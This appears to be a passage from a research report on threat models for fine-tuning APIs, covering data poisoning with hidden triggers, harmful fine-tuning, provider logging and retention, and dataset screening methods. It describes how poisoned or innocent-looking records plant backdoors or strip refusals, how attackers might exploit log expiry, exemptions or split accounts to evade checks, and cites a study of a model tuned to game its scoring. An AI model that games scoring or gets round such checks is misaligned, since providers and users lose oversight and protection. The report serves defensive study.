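*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed in November that adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. The team tried to make Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, answer in German whenever a prompt mentioned the name Michael. No record contained a word of German, so a reader would have seen nothing odd. When trained on 5,000 poisoned records alone, the model never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 clean records of the same kind, reducing the poisoned share to just under 5%, the model answered in German for 72% of prompts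 with the name and none of the others.

Longer training doesn't explain the change, because the team still got no German when it trained on the poisoned records alone for the same number of steps. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 records, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the records were poisoned and vanished when all of them were.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical explanation. In the poisoned records, the trigger always appears together with the task, so the model can't tell which of the two goes with the German answers. It tends to credit the task, which takes up much more of each record than a name does. Clean records show the same task without the behavior, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean records, the fraction of the behavior that a trigger brings out in ordinary conversation is

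$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean records resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ are the model's resistance to linking the behavior to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned records alone give an $L$ of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean records raises it to 0.76. With the same clean data but only 500 poisoned records, $L$ is 0.25, which fits the finding that the model needed about 500 before it learned anything. The formula fails for very large amounts of poison. Another small model, Gemma-3-4b, learned the behavior from 50,000 poisoned records with no clean data.

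The effect also appeared with a harmful trait. The team tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 records, varying the share that showed a model gaming how its work was scored. The rate of misaligned answers to the trigger was 4.3% before tuning, 6.7% when every record showed gaming, and 15.7% when only 20% did. In the 20% case, the rate under a normal prompt stayed at 4.5%. These figures come from the worst point in each training run, so a finished model might show less misalignment.

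A large collection of clean records therefore doesn't protect an honest customer and may complete the attack. However, a poisoner can't count on the customer's clean records to do this. When general instruction data replaced the matching clean records, the share of German answers fell to 0%, and an outsider may not know what else the customer will upload. The team tested only small models, with poison it had made itself. The threat model should state how much the poisoner knows about the rest of the dataset and give the number of clean records as well as poisoned ones. A reviewer who judges the suspicious records alone, by reading them or training a test model on them, could wrongly clear them.

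### Customers who mean harm

A misuse attacker usually fills all three roles. They hold the account, write or choose the records, and prompt the fine-tuned model. They control $p$ completely and may set it to zero. Guan and colleagues picked 100 innocent records for their effect on the model. Fine-tuning on these records raised the average harmfulness of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.18 to 3.47 when they came from Alpaca and to 3.71 when they came from Dolly, compared with 3.55 for openly harmful records. The team needed an open model's weights to choose the records, but not the target's. Records chosen with one model also damaged models from other developers, though all of these were open-weight too.

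A careful customer and a misuse attacker could upload records from the same public dataset, both with a harmful share of $p = 0$. They differ in how they selected the records and what they ask the tuned model to do. The threat model should include both differences, because the harmful share is the same in each case.

Other customers tune a model for someone else to use. If buyers know that the model no longer refuses, each of them is a misuse attacker who has no account with the provider, and the seller never has to send a harmful prompt. If users don't know how the model was tuned, they are the victims, for instance when a model presented as a financial adviser steers them into a scam. In both cases, the provider sees many people's traffic under one customer's name.

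OpenAI limits this business through its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, which require prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. An application that only uses a model for its own features needs no such approval, so a seller has an incentive to present the tuned model as a feature. Shared open-weight models pose a related risk. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes organisations that take tuned models from public collections and reuse them without repeating the safety training. Some of the models it examined had been deliberately modified to remove their refusals. Customers of a closed hosted model can pass on access but not the weights, so the provider can still switch the model off.

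The holder of a stolen account can do whatever a misuse attacker can, using the owner's money and reputation. The owner's long record of ordinary jobs makes a malicious one look ordinary. The thief may not need to start a job at all. If the owner's harmless data has already weakened a tuned model's safeguards, the thief can just prompt that model, and checks on new datasets and training jobs would miss this. The threat model for a stolen account should therefore include the account's existing models.

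### Whether attackers would frame the provider

Huang and colleagues suggest that deliberate attackers want to frame the provider and get it into legal trouble. As support, they cite AI safety legislation, in particular California's SB-1047, but no actual incident. The governor vetoed that bill in September 2024.

An obvious weakness of the plan is that the customer has to upload the data through their own account, and the provider keeps a record of the job. An openly harmful dataset would be good evidence of who caused the harmful answer. The answer would still have come from the provider's servers, but a court might ask who trained the model to give it, and why.

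Framing the provider would work better with innocent-looking records, because the customer could claim to have run an ordinary job and blame the provider for the result. The evidence on careful customers would make that claim believable. Using a stolen account would also hide the attacker, but the provider could then blame the account's owner.

A provider can't tell a safety researcher from someone building a legal case by looking at the dataset alone. Qi and colleagues were doing safety research when they tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, but OpenAI's current policies ban both "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards, so the same experiment would now need permission.

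A threat model can list framing as a possible goal, but framing is a poor default, because a defence that lets one embarrassing answer through may still stop an attacker who wants to misuse the model.

### Who is answerable for a tuned model

OpenAI's policies put most of the responsibility on the customer. They cover all use of its services, with no separate mention of customers' tuned models. OpenAI says it holds people accountable for inappropriate use, may withdraw their access and lets them appeal. The insurer would break these rules if its tuned model decided claims without human review, even if every answer were polite and correct. The policies leave it unclear how OpenAI would treat a customer whose innocent data had weakened the model's refusals, since that customer had not tried to get around the safeguards.

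Such terms apply between the company and its customer and don't determine what an injured outsider could claim from either. Where a cloud company resells another developer's model, as Amazon does with Claude 3 Haiku, the threat model should also include the developer and specify which company can suspend the account and which can withdraw the model.

European rules give few customers a developer's duties. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties for its own changes if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a given model, compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of training tokens, so fine-tuning on 5 million tokens uses about 3 million times less compute than the original training on 15 trillion. The threshold is so high that it hardly matters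 whether the customer or the company running the job counts as the modifier. But it applies only to developers' regulatory duties, and falling below it doesn't excuse anyone from liability for harm.

### Which case is the most common

Huang and colleagues say, without giving figures, that more customers upload harmful data by accident than on purpose. This is plausible because honest customers surely outnumber attackers, but its truth depends on what one counts.

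Suppose one counts tuned models that fail a safety test. Let $\alpha$ be the share of jobs that attackers run, $s$ the share of those that produce a failing model, and $r$ the share of honest jobs that do so by accident. Accidents are the more common cause when

$$(1-\alpha)\,r > \alpha\,s$$

If attackers run one job in 1,000 and succeed 90% of the time, accidents outnumber successful attacks once more than about one honest job in 1,100 goes wrong. An accident rate that high seems likely, given how often innocent data weakened refusals in small models.

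Deliberate attacks can produce more harmful answers than accidental failures, even when the attacks are much rarer. As an invented example, suppose that out of 100,000 fine-tuning jobs, attackers produce 90 failing models, and 5% of the honest jobs, about 5,000, produce one by accident. If each accidental model gives one harmful answer in its lifetime and each attacker extracts 200, attackers account for 18,000 harmful answers and honest customers for 5,000. In a case like this, a provider could reasonably put more effort into stopping the attackers.

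Public information doesn't show what share of fine-tuning customers are attackers. Microsoft mentions "hundreds of customers" using tuned versions of the OpenAI models it resells. In a group that small, a single attacker would be a few tenths of a percent, but Microsoft doesn't break the figure down by conduct. Collections of open-weight models don't show the share either. The sample in *Safety Direction Adapter* favors well-documented models and deliberately mixes types, and people who publish a model with its refusals removed don't need a hosted service.

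A provider could settle the question by sampling its own jobs at random. It would test each model before and after tuning, in the language of the training data, and have people review the training records of the models that got worse. It would then look at each account's later requests to judge intent and count the harmful answers. The sample has to be random because a study of jobs already flagged by the provider's filters would miss both careful customers and attackers who use harmless records.

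## Establishing what the provider can see and is allowed to look at

The data, the tuned model and the traffic all pass through the provider's machines, but a company can process data without anyone there reading it. For each stage of a training job, a threat model should answer four questions:

1. Can the provider technically see this?
2. May it look, under its contracts and the law?
3. Does it look in practice?
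4. Would it understand what it saw?

Suppose a thief takes over the insurer's account and uses its tuned model to write phishing letters. The provider's servers produce every letter, so the provider can technically see them all. But the insurer may have a contract that bars the provider from keeping conversations, in which case nobody can read the letters later. Even without such a contract, the provider may check only some of the traffic, and its software may not detect fraud in a polite letter about an overdue premium. The provider can check more traffic whenever it likes, but it needs the insurer's agreement before it can keep conversations, and it needs better software to detect the fraud.

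### The checks that OpenAI and Microsoft document

OpenAI tests every tuned model in 13 categories, among them hate, violence, instructions for self-harm and advice on committing illicit acts. Each category has a fixed pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if too many test examples fail in any one category. OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds or the number of examples, so an outsider can't tell how badly a model has to behave to fail. Some of the definitions are also vague, such as "advice", which OpenAI defines as advice or guidance that violates its policies.

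Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the company's own checks for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. While importing the data, Microsoft scans it for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If any of these exceeds a set severity, the job fails and the customer learns which type caused the failure. After training, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and looks for the same four types of harm in the answers. If too many answers are harmful, the customer can't deploy the model. Anyone writing a threat model for a newer model, such as o4-mini, should confirm that Microsoft applies the same checks to it.

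OpenAI has a category for advice on committing crimes, but none of Microsoft's four types (violence, sex, hate and self-harm) clearly covers it. A model tuned to write politely worded guides to insurance fraud could therefore fail at OpenAI and pass at Microsoft.

Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails either check, so an attacker loses only time on a rejected attempt. Microsoft also doesn't keep the training data in connection with the tests, and the only model result it logs is whether the model was deployable. Someone investigating an account later could count its failures but couldn't tell from the logs how close each model came to passing.

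Google and Amazon also run the training on their own machines, so they can technically see what OpenAI and Microsoft can. The answers to the other three questions depend on each company's contracts and practices, so they can't be inferred from a competitor's. Where a company's documentation doesn't settle a question, the threat model should list the answer as "unknown", because a wrong guess about whether the company performs a check would make attacks look harder or easier than they are.

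### What the provider sees at each stage

The table gives the answers for OpenAI and Microsoft.

| Item | Can it see? | May it look? | Does it look? | Would it understand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Yes | Yes, to enforce its rules | Yes, with software, before training | Openly harmful text, usually. Innocent text picked for its effect, probably not |
| Training curves | Yes | Yes, to run the job | Not as part of the published safety checks | Barely. They show how fast the model learns, not what |
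| Weights | Yes | Yes, to host and test the model | Indirectly, by testing the model's answers | Hardly, without running the model |
| Test results | Yes | Yes | Yes, before deployment | Only for the categories in the test |
| Prompts and answers | Yes, during processing | Yes, but some customers have exemptions | Yes, with software. People may review some | A blatant request, usually. A plan spread over many requests, only by linking them |
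| Account and payment details | Yes | Yes, even for exempt customers | Yes, to run the service and send bills | They show who pays, not what that person intends |

Training curves reveal little because the error falls much the same way whether a model is learning to write claims letters or malware. The provider can see more during reinforcement tuning. Microsoft automatically evaluates the model at each checkpoint to show the customer how training is going. If a hosted model does the grading, the customer's scoring instructions also pass through the provider's machines. Microsoft (2026) added three such graders in April.

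Customers' own tests are another source of evidence. OpenAI stored the tests that customers ran on its Evals platform until the customers deleted them, but it scheduled the platform to shut down on November 30, 2026.

### Retention and exemptions

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These can contain prompts, answers and the outputs of its automated classifiers. OpenAI may keep the logs longer if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people. It keeps training files and job data until the customer deletes them.

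A hostile customer can take advantage of logs expiring. Suppose one uploads a harmful dataset on March 1 and deletes the file once training ends, and the first victim complains in June. The March logs may have expired by then. OpenAI would still have the tuned model and the account details, but perhaps not the training file or the logs.

Customers can also apply for zero data retention, which OpenAI must approve. Under these stricter terms, OpenAI leaves customer content out of its abuse logs and doesn't store prompts or answers after processing a request. The tuned model's traffic runs through interfaces that qualify, but tuning jobs and training files don't, so OpenAI still stores an approved customer's training file until the customer deletes it.

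An exempt customer can therefore leave OpenAI with a copy of the dataset and none of the conversations. The dataset is enough to investigate someone who uploaded openly harmful records. But if an attacker tuned the model on innocent records, most of the evidence is in the conversations, which OpenAI's software processes only once, as they happen. The attacker would need to get OpenAI's approval for the exemption or steal an account that already has it.

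OpenAI can withdraw the exemption for a particular customer and model if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it. OpenAI promises to give the customer written notice first, so a suspected attacker would know when to stop. Whatever a customer's terms, OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its software flags them as possible child sexual abuse material.

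### Human review and data protection law

Software can scan every conversation, but people often have to decide what a suspicious one means. At Microsoft, both software and staff examine prompts and answers for harmful content and patterns of misuse. Some customers can apply to opt out of human review, though Microsoft warns that its detection of abuse may be less accurate without it. Anyone whose threat model assumes the provider has trained reviewers should therefore check whether the customer has opted out.

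Data protection law adds another limit. The insurer's letters contain names, addresses and perhaps medical details. Under European law, the insurer would normally decide why and how to use this personal data, and the provider would process it on the insurer's behalf. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) follows this division. It lets OpenAI process customers' personal data to provide and support its services, including monitoring for abuse and safety.

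Screening an upload for harmful records fits this purpose well. It is less clear that the addendum would cover a random audit to count attackers, because people would also read the training records of harmless jobs. OpenAI also needs a customer's consent to use that customer's data for other purposes. OpenAI says that sharing of fine-tuning data is off by default and that customers with zero data retention can't turn it on.

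### When one company holds the data and another made the model

If the insurer tunes GPT-4.1 through Microsoft, Microsoft holds the records and the traffic. It hosts the models on its own servers, with no live connection to the models' developers, and doesn't share customers' logs or content with those developers. OpenAI therefore can't inspect the job, although it made the model and probably knows more than Microsoft about how the model's safety training can fail.

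The split also means that someone banned by OpenAI could try to open an account with Microsoft, which might not know about the earlier conduct. An attacker could also divide a suspicious series of jobs between the two companies so that neither saw the whole series. The threat model should include separate versions of the table for the cloud company and the developer, and state which warnings, if any, the two exchange.

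### Confidential computing

Companies routinely encrypt data in storage and on its way across a network. But as Kerner explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026), a prompt sits in memory as plain text while a model processes it. Confidential computing protects the prompt during this step by running the program in hardware whose memory even the machine's administrators can't read.

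The customer needs to know what program is running in the protected memory before sending it anything secret. The hardware therefore produces a signed fingerprint of the software it has loaded, called an attestation. The customer compares this with the fingerprint of the software it expects and releases its decryption keys only if they match. The company that owns the model can protect its weights in the same way. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a design in which the weights stay encrypted until they reach the protected memory. The protection also has to cover the graphics processors that run large models.

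Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is trustworthy. Cohere says its system keeps customers' data private from both Cohere and the cloud company. It plans to publish the software so independent auditors can confirm that the software doesn't log or leak data. According to *OpenPcc* (2026), Google's comparable system, Private AI Compute, is harder to verify because Google has published neither the source code nor a finished program to inspect. The paper also notes that Anthropic has published only a high-level overview of its design.

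If a provider ran fine-tuning on such hardware, its staff might no longer be able to see the records. The provider could still check the data for safety by running its filter inside the protected hardware and receiving only the verdict. Attestation would assure both the provider and the customer that the agreed filter was in place. But nobody at the provider could read a flagged record to see whether the filter had made a mistake.

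In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the team at OpenAI that builds such systems, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among their challenges. Updates are difficult because each new version of the filter has a new fingerprint, which the customer has to decide whether to trust. So far, Cohere's product and Red Hat's design cover only the use of a finished model, so neither protects a training file.

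### Private Safety Processing

On August 19, 2026, OpenAI previewed a related system, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's existing checks on customers with zero data retention assess each interaction alone, so they can miss someone who probes the safeguards repeatedly or divides a harmful project into harmless-looking requests. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who spreads malware development over several conversations.

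The conversations stay in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI has also been developing a version in which it stores them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity but doesn't see the text. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversations, for example to appeal a suspension.

Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The American Bazaar reports that a small group of approved reviewers can read the data through a controlled system, and that a tamper-proof log records every review. Anthropic's reviewers can therefore check whether an alarm was justified, while OpenAI's staff have to rely on the signal unless the customer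 shares more.

Private Safety Processing doesn't cover tuning data. The announcement mentions only prompts and responses. OpenAI also lists tuning jobs and training files as ineligible for both zero data retention and a variant of the new system that keeps encrypted logs on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Private Safety Processing could still help with the tuned model's traffic, which runs through eligible interfaces, unless OpenAI excludes tuned models. That would be useful against an attacker whose training records looked innocent.

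How well the system works depends on who is misusing the account. If a thief or a rogue employee is using the insurer's model, the full alert goes to an honest company that holds the evidence and wants the misuse to stop. A misuse attacker who owns the account gets the same alert, may learn what to avoid from it, and has no reason to share anything with OpenAI. Because the customer can control the storage, the threat model should also state what happens if a hostile customer deletes or alters the stored conversations.

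### Developers' complaints about rejected jobs

Some developers say providers have rejected harmless jobs without a useful explanation. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes checking every record with OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged hardly any. OpenAI still refused to train on the file. A second user reported the same problem.

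The error message didn't specify whether the file contained too many examples that violated OpenAI's policies or attempted to create model outputs that violated them. The second reason could apply even if no single record broke a rule. The developer's check and OpenAI's may also have been run on different text, because the developer's script joined all the messages in a record before testing it. Either way, a study that uses the public tool as a stand-in for OpenAI's upload filter could underestimate how strict the filter is.

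A provider's test of the finished model can also give puzzling results. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reports that a tuned GPT-4.1 mini failed OpenAI's safety test. The training records paired questions about analysing data with plans for answering them. The developer then reran an earlier job that had passed, with the same dataset, random seed and settings, and the new model failed too. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, which suggests a fault or a change in the test.

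Chance can also change whether a borderline model passes. Suppose a category has 100 test prompts and a model fails if it gives more than five harmful answers. A model that gives harmful answers 4% of the time would fail about 21% of such tests. Testing more categories increases the risk of failing an acceptable model. If each of 13 categories wrongly failed an acceptable model 2% of the time, and the errors were independent, about 23% of acceptable models would fail at least one.

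Microsoft's rules caused a different problem for Ayala (2025), described in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on Microsoft's support site. Ayala's organisation was building a classifier that needed violent examples, and Microsoft had already allowed it to change the content filters on its deployed models. The fine-tuning job still failed because of violent content. This follows Microsoft's published rules, under which a customer's filter settings don't affect the fine-tuning checks. But the error message located the violent content in the validation file, which is normally used only to measure a model's performance, so its records wouldn't have changed the weights.

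These complaints show that honest customers can't always predict a rejection or find out what caused it, so a threat model shouldn't assume that customers know the rules just because the provider publishes the categories. The complaints can't establish the false positive rate, because people whose files passed had little reason to post, and nobody but the customers who posted can confirm that the rejected files were harmless.

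### What the customer cannot see

Customers, in turn, can't watch the training and may wonder whether the provider used their data. With *vTune*, the customer adds a few records that teach the model a planted response, then prompts the tuned model and looks for that response. The method needs as few as 1,600 extra training tokens and at most ten prompts, and typically costs $1 to $3. The probability of seeing such a result by chance was around $10^{-45}$. For example, if an untuned model would give the planted response once in 100,000 tries, nine matches in nine independent tries would have a probability of $(10^{-5})^9 = 10^{-45}$. The test shows that the provider trained on the data, but not that it used the promised settings or deleted the file afterwards. The planted response is also a backdoor, so a provider that screens for poisoned data might reject the records that an honest customer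 added to check its work.

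## Checking the data before training

When a customer uploads a file, the provider has not yet spent anything on training, but it can judge only the file. How well a check works depends on what a reviewer would find in the file, so a threat model should state which of five kinds of upload it assumes.

### Five kinds of upload

Some files contain openly harmful records, such as a request for help with fraud followed by a helpful answer. Any reviewer who reads one of these records will object to it. In other files, a few such records are mixed in with thousands of harmless ones, so a reviewer may never reach them.

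A reviewer may also be unable to read some records. The insurer's letters could contain internal claim codes, or be written in a language that nobody on the review team knows. In a fourth kind of upload, each record is harmless alone, but together the records teach something harmful. The last kind is ordinary data. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with the records, alone or together, but tuning on them has the unwanted side effect of weakening the model's refusals, as happened to the careful customers described earlier.

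| Upload | Check that could in principle catch it | Main weakness of that check |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful records | A content filter that judges each record | It misses harm outside its categories |
| A few harmful records among many | The same filter on every record, or a summary of the whole file | A reviewer who reads only a sample may miss them |
| Unreadable records | A test for unreadable text, followed by translation or decoding | Rare languages and technical notation also set it off |
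| Records harmless alone but not together | A whole-dataset check | The reviewer has to look for the right pattern |
| Ordinary data with a side effect | A measurement of how each record changes the model | It discards useful records and covers only the behaviour it measures |

A file's category depends on the reviewer as well as its contents. For example, a threat written in Kashmiri is unreadable to most reviewers but openly harmful to one who reads Kashmiri. The categories also assume that the file contains answers, which it may not in reinforcement tuning, so a reviewer would have to inspect the grader too.

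Even openly harmful records can get past a content filter. In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless records and 100 openly harmful ones. The model complied with 4% of harmful test requests before tuning and 98% afterwards. Filtering the data with OpenAI's public moderation tool before tuning reduced this only to 75%, while Llama Guard, an open filter from Meta, reduced it to 7%. If a threat model assumes that the provider filters the data, the most important detail to include is how good the filter is.

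The team repeated the test with 100 records that changed the model's stated identity, like those Qi and colleagues had used. Without a filter, the fine-tuned model complied with 75% of harmful requests. This time OpenAI's tool did better than Llama Guard, with compliance at 29% compared with 53%, but both figures varied a lot over five runs. Neither tool is designed to find records like these, so a good score on openly harmful data doesn't predict how well a filter will work on data that isn't openly harmful.

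### How many records to read

Software can read every record in a file, but people usually read a sample. If a share $p$ of the records is harmful, a reviewer who reads $n$ random records finds at least one harmful record with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the fraction of malicious records in a dataset is $p$ = 1%, a random sample of 100 records has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. At $p$ = 0.1%, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance, and the reviewer needs about 3,000 records to reach 95%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires about $3/p$ records.

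The formula assumes a very large file, so it slightly underestimates the chance of finding a harmful example in a small one. If ten of the insurer's 1,000 letters were harmful, a reviewer who read 300 different letters would find at least one of the ten about 97% of the time.

The calculation also makes a much bigger assumption, that the reviewer recognises every harmful record on sight. If the reviewer recognises only a fraction $r$ of them, the probability falls to $1-(1-rp)^n$. With $r$ = 0.5 and $p$ = 1%, 300 records give 78% instead of 95%, and the reviewer has to read twice as many to get back to 95%. When $r$ is zero, the reviewer finds no harmful records even after reading the whole file. The sampling arithmetic is therefore useful only for the first two rows of the table.

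Reviewers also flag harmless records by mistake. A reviewer who does this for 1% of harmless records, and reads 300 records from each file, will flag at least one record in about 95% of clean files. A single flag therefore justifies a second look but is not enough to reject the job.

If the provider tolerates some share of flagged records, as Kazdan and colleagues assume, finding a harmful record doesn't by itself stop the job. A threat model should therefore specify whether the provider deletes flagged records or rejects the whole file, and what share of flagged records triggers rejection.

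### Why judging records one at a time has a limit

Suppose a university tunes a model on 200 reference letters, half of them for men and half for women. Each letter praises the candidate as either "brilliant" or "hard-working", but 80 of the 100 letters for men say "brilliant" and only 20 of the 100 for women do. A model tuned on this file may well learn to favour men, even though every letter is fair to its subject.

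A per-record check classifies each letter separately and then counts the results. It would pass every letter here, just as it would in a balanced file where 50 letters for each group used the word "brilliant". It could reject the lopsided file only by failing letters that describe a man as brilliant, which would also fail fair letters in the balanced file. A more accurate filter wouldn't help, because the check already classifies each letter correctly.

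A whole-dataset check can compare 80 out of 100 with 20 out of 100, a gap that would almost never occur by chance if the wording had nothing to do with gender. But someone has to think of comparing men with women, and the letters could just as well favour one school, nationality or age group. A reviewer who tests 100 such features at the usual 5% significance level should expect about five false alarms in an even-handed file, and a stricter level would miss subtler patterns.

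*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, showed that checking training records or conversations one at a time cannot reliably prevent misuse through fine-tuning. The result applies only to such per-record checks, and it rests on a demonstration that recovered answers to multiple-choice questions.

### Summaries, clusters and stated purposes

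The simplest way to check a whole dataset is to summarise it. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had one AI model summarise a file chunk by chunk and another summarise the summaries, then gave the result to an auditor. The auditor is an AI agent that rates a training job's risk from 0 to 10 and can also question the tuned model.

Without the summaries, the auditor could open one record per turn, and its investigations lasted around 20 turns. Even if it spent every turn reading, it would have only an 18% chance of finding a harmful record in a file where 1% of the records were harmful ($p$ = 1%). One of the test files had that share, and the auditor struggled to catch that file until it received the summaries.

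The team tested the auditor on eight attacks, whose data had passed ordinary content moderation, and five harmless jobs, auditing each 20 times. When the auditor could only read individual records, it caught 23.1% of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate and 43.1% at a 5% rate. When it could also question the models, adding summaries raised detection from 20.3% to 43.7% at a 1% false positive rate.

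The summaries didn't always help, though. At a 1% false positive rate, an auditor that could also run a safety test adapted to the file caught 47.7% of attacks without summaries and 4.2% with them. At a 5% false positive rate, the summaries made little difference. Having more tools also led the auditor to give some harmless jobs high scores, and at a strict threshold a few such scores are enough to sharply reduce the share of attacks caught. With only 100 audits of harmless jobs, a 1% false positive rate means a single false alarm. The harmless jobs included difficult cases, such as a file in Kashmiri and one about proteins, so the false positive rate for ordinary customers could be quite different.

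Clustering groups similar records, so that a reviewer can read a few from each group instead of a random sample. The insurer's letters might fall into motor claims, home claims and complaints, and a group of 40 chemistry questions would stand out. This works when the suspicious records resemble each other and differ from the rest. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) points out that older clustering defences were built for classifiers, where planted records share a label and form a separate group. These defences fit emergent misalignment poorly, because the bad behaviour appears outside the topic of the training data. Clustering wouldn't expose the reference letters either, unless the reviewer compared the groups by gender.

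Comparing the file with the customer's stated purpose would also catch the chemistry questions. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a version of this check for data collected from many contributors, in which an AI judge rates each record on whether it fits the task, whether it is safe, and how it treats confidential information. The comparison could help with records a reviewer can't read, since someone who doesn't know Kashmiri can still ask why a British insurer needs it. But the provider has to ask for the purpose first, and a dishonest customer can write a description to match the file. A description as vague as "customer service" would rule out almost nothing, and a narrow one would lead the provider to flag legitimate records that the customer forgot to mention.

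### Forecasting what the file will teach

A reviewer can also try to predict the result of training. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a test of more than 5,000 questions, each asking whether tuning a given model on a given dataset would make a particular fault, such as flattery or deception, significantly more common. They scored forecasters by AUROC, here the probability that a forecaster gives a higher score to a case where the fault appeared than to one where it didn't, so random guessing gives 0.5.

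Leading AI models did little better than guessing when the team showed them 100 records and asked for a forecast, scoring from 0.48 to 0.65. The team's own system scored 0.801. It uses an AI agent to search a file of 1,000 records, read 100 to 200 of them and report any corrupting patterns. Another model then scores how consistently the file pushes towards each fault. A simple statistical formula combines those scores with how often the fault appeared in earlier jobs and how prone the base model already was to it. One of the leading models, given the same numbers, ranked the cases almost as well, at 0.785, but its probabilities were much less accurate.

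Even with the better score, the system was right only 69.7% of the time on a set where half the cases developed the fault. It also checks only a sample of each file. If 1% of the records are harmful ($p$ = 1%), the sample would include at least one of them in roughly 63% to 87% of files, and one odd record may not look like a pattern.

The team then used the forecasts to choose which of 1,000 ordinary chat records to delete, all of which had passed OpenAI's moderation. On multiple-choice tests, this filtering left the least added misbehaviour in all four tuned models, with one tie. Results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of records at random. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, measured misbehaviour rose by 0.09 with the forecasts and 0.13 with no filtering, a difference within the margin of error. The method is promising for choosing which files to inspect more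 closely, but the evidence for using it to clean them is weak.

Another approach is to look for the effect inside the model. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected records that people and AI models had screened to remove any visible link to a particular preference. After tuning on 8,747 of them, Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader 98.4% of the time, up from 9.4%. A keyword search and GPT-4o, used as a judge, both predicted no effect.

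The team averaged the model's internal representations of the records, which are the numbers it computes as it reads them. They added this average to the untuned model's representations while it answered test questions. For Qwen3-14B, this correctly predicted an increase in three of four preferences. For the fourth, it predicted that the model would name New York more often, but tuning cut the rate from 75.8% to 3.4%. The predicted rate for Reagan was only 22%. These results are also a best case, because the team tried several strengths for the added signal and reported the best one. A provider screening a new file wouldn't know which strength to choose.

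These tests used datasets that didn't change in response to the check. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues reported a stress test at Anthropic in which training data passed a screen similar to those the company uses and still misaligned a small research model.

### Measuring the influence of records

Detecting ordinary data that has a side effect requires measuring each record's effect on the model rather than judging its content. According to *DataShield* (2026), existing methods use one of three signals: the model's error on the records (its loss), the direction in which a record would move the weights (its gradient), or the model's internal representation of the record.

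The gradient method follows from the way training works. Let $\ell(h;\theta)$ be the model's loss on a harmful answer $h$, which is low when the model finds that answer probable. Let $g_x$ and $g_h$ be the gradients for a training record $x$ and for $h$. One small training step on $x$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the loss on $h$ to approximately

$$\ell(h;\theta-\eta g_x) \approx \ell(h;\theta) - \eta\, g_h \cdot g_x$$

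If $g_h \cdot g_x$ is positive, training on $x$ makes the harmful answer more probable, however innocent $x$ looks. The provider can calculate this score for every record and remove the records with the highest scores. Under this approximation, the effects of different records add up, so the provider could also sum the scores to judge the whole file. The approximation gets worse as training moves the weights further from their starting values.

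Hu and colleagues' GradShield works in a similar way, but uses the model's tendency to begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" rather than "I", as in "I can't help with that". It first trains the model on the full file and runs a safety test, and scores the records only if the model fails. In the two tests described above, it cut compliance with harmful requests from 98% to 1% for openly harmful records and from 75% to 1% for the identity records. Scoring takes about as long as one pass of training, so it adds roughly 25% to the training time of a four-pass job. Retraining on the remaining records takes additional time.

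The method works less well when most of the file is harmful. At $p$ = 90%, the model still complied with 25% of harmful requests after two rounds of filtering, though a provider would presumably reject such a file. The method also depends on an accurate safety test, so the team excluded backdoors and encoded data.

Reddy and colleagues made influence scoring fast enough for very large files by calculating gradients only for the last four blocks of layers in a small model and compressing the results. Scoring 939,343 records from Tulu 3, a popular public instruction dataset, took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. They compared each record with 43,469 examples of unsafe answers, removed the 20% that scored highest and tuned three small models on the rest.

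The team then attacked the models with text optimised to stop them from refusing. The table shows how often the attack worked, including for a comparison in which an AI judge chose the 20% by reading the content.

| Model | All records | AI judge removed 20% | Influence scores removed 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

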